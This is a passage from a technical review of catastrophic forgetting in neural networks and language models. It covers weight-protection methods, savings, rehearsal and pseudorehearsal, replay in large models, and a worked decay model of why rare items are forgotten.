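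This is probably why extra study didn't help Ratcliff's encoders distinguish studied items from new ones. The outcome seems to depend on the settings, since Kortge's encoders generally got better at this with longer study when their starting weights were larger.

Sharkey and Sharkey found that solutions confined to the trained items kept the ability to discriminate, but that new training easily disrupted them. They proposed a model that they said was guaranteed to prevent both this disruption and the loss of discrimination. The model was essentially a look-up table and needs a lot of memory, though by their comparison no more than other proposed remedies.

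### Protecting the weights that matter

Later methods tried to keep the network's weights at values where the loss on old items stays low, rather than changing the hidden patterns. An early example, *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* (2002), used random noise to estimate the shape of the old items' loss, then trained on a combination of that estimate and the new items' loss. This significantly reduced catastrophic interference.

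The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. After the network has learned the old task, the method estimates how important each weight is, meaning how sharply the old loss would rise if that weight changed. It then adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)²

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Unimportant weights can move freely, and important ones behave as if a spring held them in place.

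In the worked example, the importances are 1, 1 and 0, because the old input doesn't use the third weight. With strong protection, learning the new item changes only the third weight, which falls by 1.5. The weights become (0.5, 0.5, −1.5), and both items are then correct.

The protection is crude because it rates each weight separately. Suppose a later item has the input (1, 0, 0) and the target −1. The first two weights could change to −1 and 2, which would satisfy the new item and keep the old output at 1. But the penalty resists both changes, even though their effects on the old output cancel out. As more tasks arrive, more weights become hard to change and the network has less freedom to learn. This is the stability-plasticity dilemma again, but the developer can now adjust the balance by setting λ.

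### Where the damage occurs in large models

Small networks have one hidden layer, so damage can occur in only a few places. A large language model has dozens of layers. If forgetting were concentrated in a few of them, developers could protect those layers and train the rest freely.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, claims to have found such a concentration. The paper reports that twenty models trained on coding, then mathematics, then medical questions changed most in their middle layers. This result is not safe to rely on, because ten of the models are closed, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and only their developers hold the weights. The paper gives a standard training recipe for all twenty but does not explain how a single outside researcher could have applied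 it to these ten.

The paper's main measurements would not settle the question even if the access were explained, because they show only how far weights and activations moved, and a larger movement does not necessarily do more damage. In the worked example, the third weight moved by 1.5 under protection and did no harm, while in ordinary training the second weight moved by only 0.75 and caused all the damage. A more direct test copies a layer's activations from the earlier checkpoint into the later one and checks whether the old ability returns. The paper includes a test of this kind on the open models, but that test comes from the same set of experiments.

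The better-controlled experiments by Palit and colleagues and by O'Neill and colleagues suggest that new training may damage a model's ability to retrieve old knowledge more than the stored knowledge itself. But both teams used invented facts, which may be easier to disrupt than knowledge that appeared in thousands of different contexts during pretraining.

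## What re-exposure does: relearning, rehearsal and separate memories

A network that fails on an old item may still relearn it with less training than a comparable new item would need. Psychologists call this difference "savings", a measure that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885.

### Relearning lost items

The three-weight example shows where savings can come from. Learning the new item lowered the output for the old input from 1 to 0.25, leaving an error of 0.75. A network that had learned only the new item would have the weights (0, −0.5, −0.5) and would output −0.5 for the old input, an error of 1.5. In general, with an overlap of *s*, the earlier training still raises the output for the old input by 1 − *s*². Here that is 0.75, so three quarters of what the network learned is still there, although any test would count the item as lost.

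Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for savings in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. They trained it on the ones facts and then on the twos, which made it forget the ones, and then trained it on a mixed set of 30 ones and threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three epochs and to 97.5% in five, averaged over ten runs. This speed alone is weak evidence of savings, because over the same five epochs the network did about as well on the threes, which it had not been trained on before. It had already learned how the input and output units code digits, which helps with any new sum.

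The savings appeared over a longer period, the first 25 epochs, when the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A network that started from random weights learned both sets equally well, so the threes were not harder in themselves. Training on the twos shouldn't have favoured either set, because the codes for 1 and 3 overlap equally with the code for 2. So the network had kept something specific to the ones, though the advantage was smaller than the first five epochs suggest.

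Their other demonstration used a network that turns the spelling of a word into its pronunciation. Seidenberg and McClelland had trained it on 2,897 one-syllable words. "Pint" looks like "tint" but doesn't rhyme with it, and 20 extra trials on "pint" raised the network's error on "tint". Two trials on "tint" then brought the error below its starting level. This is better evidence of quick repair than of savings, because the demonstration had no unfamiliar word for comparison. The two trials on "tint" probably also raised the error on "pint", for the same reason that training on "pint" had raised the error on "tint".

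Savings help only if the learner meets the item again, and French (1997) points out in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* that an animal in a harsh environment may not get that chance. He also constructed a case with no savings. A network with four hidden units learned to copy twelve eight-digit patterns. It then learned two more patterns, chosen to do as much damage as possible, that broke the copying rule, so that 11110000 had to produce 00001111 and vice versa. Relearning the twelve patterns then took as long as learning them had, and the network's unaided score on them never exceeded 1% in 50 runs. Learning rates as low as 0.0001 made no difference.

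### Text that comes back by itself

A model sometimes recovers a lost item without another exposure to it. Palit and colleagues' model recovered some of its lost biographies that way, and rewording a prompt can sometimes restore an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that items resurfaced during ordinary pretraining.

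They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two open models whose developers published many checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. They picked passages that appeared only once in that data and that a compression program could shorten by less than a fifth, which excluded repetitive text. At each checkpoint they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a passage, had it generate the next 64, and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the original text.

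The models never memorized most of these passages. For the rest, the number of edits needed to make the output match the passage rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. For some passages, Pythia's output needed more than 50 edits out of 64 tokens at step 10,000, but fewer than ten at some point in the next 10,000 steps.

To test whether the earlier weights already held these passages, Duan and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to every weight of the earlier checkpoint. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the best result. The noise brought back the passages that later resurfaced, but not passages that the model never memorized or had not yet seen. Generating 200 different continuations from the unaltered model did not bring back the resurfacing passages. The researchers concluded that further training affects a memorized passage much like random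 noise, which can hide it at one checkpoint and reveal it at another. The model's loss was also much lower on the hidden passages than on passages it had not memorized, so loss can reveal a memory that doesn't show in the model's output.

It is less certain that a single exposure was enough. The paper prints two passages, a bot's standard reply in a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system and a blogger's standard disclaimer about product claims. Text like this circulates in many near copies. Duan and colleagues repeated their analysis without passages that had a match of 30 tokens or more elsewhere in the data, but a shorter match would pass that filter and could act as another exposure. The noise test still shows that the weights at step 10,000 held the passages, whether the model learned them from one exposure or several.

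### Taking turns

Rehearsal, also called replay, means mixing old items, or substitutes for them, into new training. To see how it works, suppose that the network in the three-weight example goes back to the old item after learning the new one and then keeps alternating between them, learning each item fully before switching.

| Training so far | Weights | Old output (target 1) | New output (target −1) |
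|---|---|---|---|
| Old, new | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| … then old | (0.88, 0.13, −0.75) | 1 | −0.63 |
| … then new | (0.88, −0.06, −0.94) | 0.81 | −1 |
| … then old | (0.97, 0.03, −0.94) | 1 | −0.91 |
| … then new | (0.97, −0.02, −0.98) | 0.95 | −1 |

Each turn on the new item still worsens the output for the old one, but by less each time. After successive turns on the new item, the old item's output is 0.25, then 0.81, then 0.95, so each round cuts the remaining error to a quarter of its previous size. The weights move toward (1, 0, −1), which gives the correct output for both items.

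How much each round reduces the error depends on the overlap *s* between the two items. Correcting the old item disturbs the new one by a fraction *s* of the correction, and correcting the new item passes a fraction *s* of that disturbance back, so each round multiplies the error by *s*². With an overlap of 0.5, the old item's error falls from 0.75 to below 0.05 in two further rounds. With an overlap of 0.9 and the same targets, the error starts at 1.71 and takes 17 further rounds to fall below 0.05. Alternating between the items works only if some setting of the weights satisfies both, and it works slowly if the items are similar but need different answers.

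The effect extends beyond this small example. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result by Evron and colleagues that linear models trained by gradient descent forget less when tasks recur. The effect also fits the results of Hetherington and Seidenberg's gradual schedule, where learning the fourth set of problems disrupted performance on the ones problems less than learning earlier sets did.

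Rehearsal needs the old items, though, and a learner often doesn't have them. French's example was his grandfather's kitchen table, which he had not seen for twenty years but still remembered vividly, despite seeing thousands of other tables since. If people needed to see old things again to remember them, he should have forgotten it. He suggested that the brain produces its own approximations of old memories and uses these as reminders.

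### Rehearsing without the old data

In 1995 Robins proposed a way to do this in a network, called pseudorehearsal. Ans and Rousset (2000) describe the procedure in *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*. Once the network has learned a first set of items, the researcher feeds it random inputs and records its output for each. These input-output pairs, called pseudopatterns, sample what the network currently computes, but they need not match anything it was taught. The researcher then mixes them into training on the second set. Training stops when the network gets the new items right, regardless of its error on the pseudopatterns.

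The three-weight network shows why this can work and why it sometimes doesn't. After learning the old item, its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The table shows the result of then training it on the new item and one pseudopattern until it gets both right.

| Random input | Recorded output | Old output afterwards (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
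| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.5 | Training never settles |

The input (0, 1, 0) gives perfect protection because it holds the second weight still, and that is the only weight the two items share. The input (0, 0, 1) makes forgetting worse because it holds the third weight still, so the second has to make the whole correction. The last input is the new item itself, and its pseudopattern trains the network to keep giving the answer that the new training is supposed to change. Three pseudopatterns could fix all three weights and leave the network unable to learn anything. French similarly warned that his larger networks might fail to settle with too many pseudopatterns.

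French's model uses two networks of the same shape. One stores what the system already knows, and the other learns from the outside world. When a new item arrives, the storage network turns random inputs into pseudopatterns, and the learning network trains on these together with the new item. Once the learning network has learned them all, the system copies its weights into the storage network.

He tested the model on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress, ten from each party. The networks learned to identify each member's party from 16 votes, one member at a time. An answer counted as exact if it was within 0.2 of the target. After the twentieth member, an ordinary network gave exact answers for about 40% of the members, a two-network model with five pseudopatterns per item for 65%, and one with 50 per item for 85%. A network that always answered with the same party would score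 50%, so the ordinary network's 40% is little evidence of memory.

The pseudopatterns also made forgetting less abrupt. In the ordinary network, the average error on the nineteenth member was already above the 0.2 limit once the network had learned the twentieth. With 25 pseudopatterns per item, the error rose gradually with the item's age, and the last eight members stayed within the limit. French considered this much closer to the way people forget.

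Ans and Rousset also used two networks but made better pseudopatterns. A single pass of random input gives noisy pairs, and in their tests a system that relied on such pairs could not learn the second set of items at all. They therefore trained each network to reproduce its input as well as give the answer. To make a pseudopattern, the system feeds a random input to the network, then uses the network's reproduction as the next input, repeating this cycle five times before recording the result. By then the input is less like noise and better reflects what the network learned earlier.

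The system first learned 916 sums in ordinary decimal notation, then 229 sums in base eight, where 07 + 46 = 53 becomes 07 + 56 = 65. An extra code in the input marked which kind of sum it was. Recall of the decimal sums dipped when the new training began, then returned to 100% while the network was still learning the base-eight sums. In a harder version, the first task was to take the larger digit in each column, so that 07 and 46 gave 47. Recall of this task, which is unrelated to addition, took longer to recover but also reached 100%. Without the pseudopatterns, the network forgot much of the decimal task and nearly all of the larger-digit task.

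Useful pseudopatterns don't have to look like the old items. In a separate test, Ans and Rousset taught one network 20 random associations and used its pseudopatterns to train a second, empty network. They threw away the 87.3% of pseudopatterns that came close to one of the 20. The second network still learned all 20 associations perfectly from the rest, because it copied the first network's overall pattern of responses, which included those associations.

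*Self-refreshing memory in artificial neural networks* (Ans, Rousset and colleagues, 2004) extended the method to ordered sequences. Rehearsing single, unordered pseudopatterns protected an old sequence, because each pseudopattern already includes the context that marks the network's position in a sequence. Rehearsing made-up sequences failed to protect it.

### Hippocampus and neocortex

The two-network models resemble complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus later reactivates its stored experiences so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, mixed with what it has already learned. According to the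 theory, a neocortex that learned everything quickly would suffer catastrophic forgetting.

French accepted the division but objected that slow learning is not enough, citing his experiment with the twelve patterns. He argued that the neocortex would also need reminders of what it already knows, and that the original experiences are often gone. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the 1995 theory already relied on mixing old and new material, and French's pseudopatterns were a suggestion about where the old material could come from.

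Experiments on rats posed a more serious problem for the theory. McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*, describes how Tse and colleagues trained rats to link six flavours with six places in an arena where food was buried. The rats learned slowly, over many sessions. Tse and colleagues then replaced two of the pairs with new ones for a single session, and the next day the rats knew where to look. Two days after that session, the researchers damaged the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats remembered both the old and the new pairs but could not learn others. The neocortex had evidently learned the new pairs within two days, faster than the 1995 theory suggested. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats learned nothing from one session.

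McClelland's explanation was that the new pairs fitted what the rats already knew. He tested this on the network from the 1995 paper, which learns facts about eight living things, such as that a canary is a bird and can fly. After training the network on all eight, he trained it on one new animal alone. It quickly learned about a trout, which swims like the other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like the other birds, with little damage to what it knew about the original eight. Learning about a penguin, a bird that swims and does not fly, took many more presentations and did considerable damage. The 1995 paper had used the penguin to demonstrate catastrophic forgetting, and McClelland acknowledged that it had not stressed how much the result depended on that choice.

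Mixing the original examples back into training reduced the damage from learning the penguin. It also slowed the learning of the trout and the cardinal, for which rehearsal was hardly needed. Rehearsal is therefore worthwhile mainly when new material contradicts the old, as the formula *s* × (*t* − *s*) suggests.

The network is far simpler than a rat's brain, and it learned facts about animals rather than places in an arena. McClelland acknowledged both limits. But the simulation shows that a network with a single set of weights can learn quickly with little interference.

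### When old material keeps coming back

Most experiments on forgetting never present the earlier material again, but real data often repeat. A robot working in one building, for example, encounters the same rooms and objects repeatedly. Lesort and colleagues trained image networks on long sequences of tasks in which earlier image classes kept reappearing.

In Lesort and colleagues' first experiment, a network learned to tell apart five of the hundred classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. It then trained on a series of other tasks, made from different classes with their pixels rearranged. Accuracy on the first five classes fell sharply between visits, even when the network returned to them every five tasks. The researchers also measured accuracy after one epoch of retraining on those classes. This accuracy fell only slowly when the network never otherwise returned to them. When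 it did return, this accuracy rose over time, and faster with more frequent visits.

These are savings that build up from one visit to the next, though an ordinary test between visits does not detect them. Part of the improvement may be a general skill with pictures rather than memory for those five classes. Hetherington and Seidenberg made their comparison with the threes to rule out that possibility.

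In longer sequences, the gains also appeared without retraining. Each task now contained a random few of the classes, and the test always covered all of them. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, knowledge didn't seem to accumulate over the first tasks, but accuracy climbed as the sequence grew, until most versions of the training method matched ordinary interleaved training. Lesort and colleagues got the most reliable results when they stopped the network from changing its output weights for classes absent from the current task. This removes one source of damage, so plain gradient descent doesn't account for all of the gains.

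The network did not benefit equally on all classes. In one experiment each CIFAR-100 class had its own chance of appearing in a task, and Lesort and colleagues compared networks of different widths, meaning with more or fewer units per layer. These are the average accuracies over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks:

| Chance that a class appears in a task | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|
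| 10% or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network did well on classes that came back at least every ten tasks or so, and extra width helped most with those that came back every 10 to 100 tasks. It showed almost no learning of the rarest classes. But a class with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each task comes up in only about five tasks out of 1,000, so these results don't separate the effect of long gaps from the effect of few exposures.

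Training for more epochs on each task improved overall accuracy up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned.

Lesort and colleagues used the pattern in the table to decide what to rehearse. They left out the frequent classes, which the network remembered anyway, and the very rare ones, to save computing time. On a set of 100 picture classes, rehearsing only the classes that came back every 10 to 100 tasks added 21% to the computation needed for training, whereas rehearsing every earlier class would have added 873%. For the same amount of computation, this selective rehearsal was more accurate than rehearsing classes at random, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

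### Replay in language models

Language models can make pseudopatterns without random noise, by writing text that resembles their training data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used such text for rehearsal in *Forgetting in Language Models*. In a small test, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then addition modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. When the team mixed in examples of the earlier tasks generated by a frozen copy of the model, the forgetting disappeared.

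They also tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model already tuned to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model writes passages like those in its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay about Cinderella or the first lines of a Python program. The team trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalized any change in its predictions on this self-generated text. The penalty almost entirely prevented the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

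The pretraining data of Llama's developers is not public, so Marek and colleagues also used text from another model's pretraining for rehearsal. Penalizing changes in Llama's predictions on this text worked just as well, but training Llama to predict the text itself caused more forgetting than no rehearsal at all. They think this is probably because Llama then had to learn a third kind of text on top of Verilog, while the penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions.

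Rehearsal also has a limit, because a network needs spare capacity to hold both old and new material. Marek and colleagues trained two small models of the same kind, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. When they trained both on more Spanish, with rehearsal, the first improved without getting worse at English. The second had no spare capacity left, so any gain in Spanish made its English worse. Many commercial models are small for the amount of text they were trained on, because small models are cheaper to run, so this limit could matter in practice.

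Training with a lower learning rate also reduced forgetting but took many more steps, as Rueckl had noted for older networks. Below a certain rate, forgetting fell no further. With rehearsal, the team's networks forgot little even at a high learning rate. Slow learning made no difference in French's twelve-pattern experiment, but that was an extreme case he had designed to cause conflict.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, compared rehearsal with methods that hold the weights near their old values. They analysed a single-layer language model, simplified enough to treat mathematically. Holding the weights near their old values changed only how fast the model forgot, not its final state. Rehearsal changed the final state, and even a small share of old data made a substantial difference. They reported matching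 results in larger models trained on invented biographies.

The first half of that result doesn't hold for every network. In the three-weight example, elastic weight consolidation changed where the weights ended up, and the network answered both items correctly. But the second half is consistent with Marek and colleagues' findings and with the alternation example, where training on the old item again moves the weights toward values that work for both items.

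Rehearsal requires choosing what to rehearse and when. Developers commonly use a fixed share, such as 10% old text in every batch. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the choice on the model's current state. At each step, the method draws twice as many passages as it needs, half old and half new. It scores each old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the start, a direct measure of forgetting. It scores each new passage by how much the model still has to learn, compared with a copy that has already trained on the new material alone. The highest-scoring passages go into the batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so nearly all the training goes to new text, and old text enters as the model begins to forget it.

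Thede and colleagues tested the method on Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B, whose original pretraining data they could use. When they trained it on legal text, its loss on general text rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 when they used a fixed 10% share of old text, a 43% reduction in forgetting. The model learned the legal text equally well in both cases. Its scores on a set of general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method's advantage on such tests was smaller for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, for which they had to use Nemotron's pretraining data as a substitute.

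The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train the extra copy beforehand and to score every candidate passage before each step. The legal-text result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better passages and how much from using a different amount of old text.

The result is clearer for training on German text, where the method ended up using 24% old text, between the two fixed shares that Thede and colleagues also tried, 17% and 32%. Both fixed shares reduced forgetting in every category of knowledge, but the categories the model forgot most without rehearsal were still the ones it forgot most with it. The new method rehearsed those categories more often, which narrowed the differences. For each extra unit of forgetting a category showed without rehearsal, 0.39 remained with the new method, compared with 0.93 and 0.78 with the fixed shares. The amount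 of rehearsal can't explain this, since the 32% run used more old text. All three runs trained on the same number of tokens, so the difference in forgetting came from which old passages the model saw and when.

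## Why rare items should be forgotten more than frequent ones

Ordinary pretraining already rehearses old material, because the same items keep recurring in shuffled text. Frequent items recur much sooner than rare ones, which is a reason to expect forgetting to hurt rare items most.

### The argument

Training on other material undoes part of what a model learned from an exposure, and a longer gap leaves more steps for this to happen. Rare items have longer gaps on average, so the model has usually forgotten more of a rare item by the time it comes back. If the model forgets nearly everything between exposures, each exposure starts almost from scratch, and the model never learns more about the item than it can from one exposure, however long training lasts.

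This conclusion follows only if rare and frequent items are alike in other ways. The model has to learn as much from one exposure to a rare item as from one exposure to a frequent item, and forget both at the same rate while training on other data.

Several papers have made versions of this argument. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park et al., 2024) proposed a "learnability threshold" to explain why language models do badly on obscure facts. If the gap between exposures is longer than this threshold, the model forgets the fact completely each time and cannot learn it "regardless of the duration of the pretraining". *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier et al., 2025) gave much the same account, in which the batches that follow a rare fact overwrite it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft et al., 2026)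 described an "update-and-forget loop" that affects small models more than large ones. *Learning Under Forgetting* (Gao, Zhang and Sun, 2026) turned the idea into a mathematical theory of which items a model retains through training.

### A model of decay between exposures

A simple model can put numbers on the argument, although it is an illustration and not a description of any real network. Each item has a strength between 0 (nothing learned) and 1 (fully learned). An exposure closes a fraction *a* of the distance to 1, so with *a* = 0.5 it raises a strength of 0.2 to 0.6. Between exposures the strength decays, and a gap of *G* steps multiplies it by

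*r* = exp(−*G*/*T*)

If the decay time *T* is 1,000 steps, an item keeps 90% of its strength after a gap of 100 steps, 37% after 1,000 and almost none after 10,000.

If all the gaps are the same length, the strength settles into a repeating cycle. Let *x* be the strength just before an exposure. The exposure raises it to *x* + *a*(1 − *x*), and the gap then multiplies that by *r*, which has to bring it back to *x*. Solving for *x* gives

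*x* = *ra* / (1 − (1 − *a*)*r*)

The table shows the results for *a* = 0.5 and *T* = 1,000.

| Gap (steps) | Strength just before an exposure | Strength just after it | Average strength before an exposure, if gaps vary randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

An item that appears every 10 steps stays close to full strength, while the strength of one that appears every 10,000 steps rises to 0.5 at each exposure and falls back almost to zero before the next.

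The strengths settle quickly. An item with a gap of 1,000 steps has a strength of 0.18 before its second exposure, 0.22 before its third and 0.23 before its fifth. After that, each exposure only restores the strength lost since the previous one. This matches Chang and colleagues' claim that longer training doesn't help, but in the decay model strength falls gradually as the gap grows, with no sharp threshold.

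Random mixing produces gaps of varying length, which helps rare items a little because some of their exposures come close together. Gao and colleagues analysed nearly the same model with a fixed chance of exposure at each step. In the notation used above, their formula for the average strength comes to approximately

*a* / (*a* + *G*/*T*)

where *G* is now the average gap. The formula also shows that an item whose exposures each teach a tenth as much ends up, on average, as weak as an item that appears a tenth as often.

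Huang and colleagues showed how exponential decay can arise from gradient descent. Their smallest example has one neuron and two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. The neuron can serve either task or compromise between them, but it can't serve both fully. Once it mostly serves the common task, an exposure to the rare task tilts it slightly toward the rare one. Each later step on the common task removes a fraction 2η of that tilt, where η is the learning rate. After *G* such steps about exp(−2η*G*) of the tilt remains, so a learning rate of 0.0005 would give the decay time of 1,000 steps in the table.

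When they added a second neuron, each task used one and the network kept the rare task. They argue that something similar happens in larger networks. A wide network can learn its common tasks almost completely, and the small remaining error produces weak updates that stop overwriting what the network has learned about rare tasks. In the decay model, this corresponds to a longer *T*. Only the ratio of *G* to *T* matters, so if *T* were 10,000 steps, an item with a gap of 1,000 would have a strength of 0.83 before each exposure instead of 0.23.

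The exponential shape is the least certain part of the model. Chang and colleagues' measurements on language models fit a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens, so the exponential may overstate forgetting over long gaps.

### What the model predicts

Performance on an item should rise after each exposure and decay until the next. For frequent items, these swings are too small to notice. For an item with a gap of 1,000 steps between exposures, strength would be 0.61 straight after one exposure and 0.23 just before the next, so the result of a single test of rare items depends heavily on when it happens.

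Savings would reduce this effect only slightly. If the network relearns a faded item faster than a new one, *a* is larger than 0.5 after the first exposure. Raising it to 0.9 increases the strength at the end of a 1,000-step gap from 0.23 to 0.34. That strength can't exceed 0.37, because even a perfectly learned item fades to that level over the gap.

Longer gaps should also hurt when the total number of exposures stays the same. Suppose one item appears once every 100 steps and another appears ten times in a row every 1,000 steps. They have the same frequency, but just before the next exposure the evenly spread item has a strength of 0.83 and the clumped item 0.37. Ten exposures in a row bring the clumped item's strength almost to 1, but the last few add little, and most of that strength is lost during the long gap. Huang and colleagues found that longer gaps hurt in a matched-frequency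 test, which changes the gap and keeps the number of exposures the same.

As long as training continues on the same mixture of data, the network should forget little about frequent items, because it sees them again before much is lost. If a later checkpoint's performance has dropped as much on frequent items as on rare ones, this form of forgetting is not the cause, and the cause is probably something that affects all items at once.

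Worse performance on rare items is not enough to confirm the argument. In *Memory for Multiplication Facts*, Dallaway trained networks on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Children meet small problems more often in textbooks, and Dallaway imitated this by varying the size of the weight changes, from full size for 2 × 2 down to a tenth of that for 9 × 9. Every problem still appeared in every pass through the data. The networks' response times then correlated modestly with those of adults (*r* = 0.36), and the correlation dropped to 0.19 after long further training with equal-sized changes. In the decay model, Dallaway's method lowers *a* for the "rare" problems but doesn't change their gaps, so the networks showed a frequency effect even though no problem had longer gaps than any other.

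### The rarest items have little to lose

The rarest items should end up weakest, but the decay model predicts that they are not the ones that lose the most when conditions get worse. Suppose developers dilute the training data with nine times as much unrelated text, making every gap ten times longer.

| Gap before and after | Strength before and after | Strength lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 → 100 | 0.98 → 0.83 | 0.15 |
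| 100 → 1,000 | 0.83 → 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 0.23 → 0.00 | 0.23 |

The item of middle frequency loses the most, because the frequent item still returns before it is forgotten and the rare item was already weak. An item whose gap was already 10,000 steps would lose nothing measurable. The losses would be the same if the gaps did not change and decay became ten times faster instead.

Measuring the loss as a share of each item's initial strength changes the ranking. The frequent item loses 16%, the middle one 73% and the rare one nearly all. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about which items lost the most if one reported percentage points and the other proportions.

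Gao and colleagues found a similar hump in a small neural network that learned 512 arbitrary associations. They caused forgetting with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step, and showed the network some associations about 3.4 times as often as others. The extra exposures raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 with no weight decay, by 0.18 at a decay of 1.2% per step, and by 0.04 at 2.1%. More frequent exposure helped most when forgetting was substantial but did not erase everything.

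The formula for average strength was much worse at predicting the size of these effects. Its typical error was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 for a rule that used only the decay rate and not frequency. It is therefore safer to use the decay model to predict the direction and shape of an effect than its size.

Real language models also seem to learn too little about rare items to forget much. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) tracked models through further pretraining on updated facts. The models' performance on frequently mentioned entities improved in the early passes and then got worse. They learned little about rarely mentioned entities and never learned some of them at all, so a graph of forgetting alone would make the rare entities look well retained.

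### What happens during the gap

The decay model treats every step in a gap as equally harmful. Real training steps vary, and some of them help.

A network can practise an item more often than the item appears, because training on related items can strengthen it too. Suppose an item appears only every 10,000 steps but has 100 relatives that are just as rare, and each exposure to a relative closes 5% of the item's remaining distance to full strength. On average one relative appears every 100 steps, and the item's strength settles at about 0.3 instead of 0. A rare regular verb is a plausible example, because the network practises the same "-ed" ending on every other regular verb, while a rare irregular verb gets no such help.

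Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a simple network whose items share weights. What the network retains depends on how much support each shared pattern gets from all the items that use it, not on how frequent any one item is. Chang and colleagues likewise expect the number of related facts to shift their learnability threshold. The gap argument should therefore work best for arbitrary facts, such as a birthday or a serial number, that the network gets no help reconstructing from the rest of the data.

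Training on one item can also make a network forget a similar item that needs a different answer, as "pint" did to "tint" in Hetherington and Seidenberg's demonstration. Thousands of steps on unrelated text might cause less forgetting. A frequent item with close competitors could therefore be forgotten more between exposures than a rare item with none, and we can't tell from an item's frequency how many competitors it has.

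Pouransari and colleagues instead attribute the damage to dissimilar text. Both views can be right if the damage has more than one source. Similar items with different answers conflict in any network that represents them alike, while unrelated items conflict when the network is too small to give them separate weights, as in Huang and colleagues' one-neuron example.

Pouransari and colleagues built a language model that reduces the second kind of conflict. Besides its ordinary weights, the model has a large bank of memory blocks, each trained only on documents about similar topics. The researchers asked models for the atomic numbers of the 118 chemical elements. On the 20% of elements mentioned least often in the training data, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right, and the same model with memory blocks got 83%. If similar text caused most of the forgetting, gathering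 it into one block should have lowered accuracy.

Extra capacity could explain some of this gain. The model uses blocks amounting to about a tenth of its size for any one question, but the whole bank is far larger. A control model used the same amount of added memory per question, but the memory was a fixed set used for every question. On a trivia test, the ordinary model scored 35%, the control 39% and the version with topic-specific blocks 45%, so the gain doesn't come just from using more parameters per question. The control can't show how much of the remaining gain comes from protection against overwriting and how much from the larger bank.

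### Recovery before an item returns

In the decay model, strength only falls until the next exposure. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Reawakening knowledge*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten training steps on each, and went through the articles five times in the same order. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose as expected until around the 60th article, then began to fall. By the end of the round, the model had regained more than half of what it had lost, before training on the first article again.

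The recovery depended on the fixed order. When Yang and colleagues kept the first article in place and reshuffled the other 99 in every round, the loss on the first article kept rising until the model trained on it again. The model never saw two articles in the same context, so it couldn't have learned directly that one follows another. The recovery was much weaker in a model with 160 million parameters than in one with 410 million, and models trained from random weights had to be wide and deep enough to show it clearly.

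Yang and colleagues think that articles next to each other in the sequence come to have similar representations. In support of this, they found that training on an article lowered the loss on the articles just before and just after it. They also reproduced the recovery in a small mathematical model with two kinds of weights. The fast weights jump to the solution for the current article. The slow weights change a little at each step, which moves each article's solution closer to the solution for the one before. Over many rounds, the solutions form a ring in training order. The fast weights go around the ring once per round, moving away from the first article's solution and then approaching it again as the round ends.

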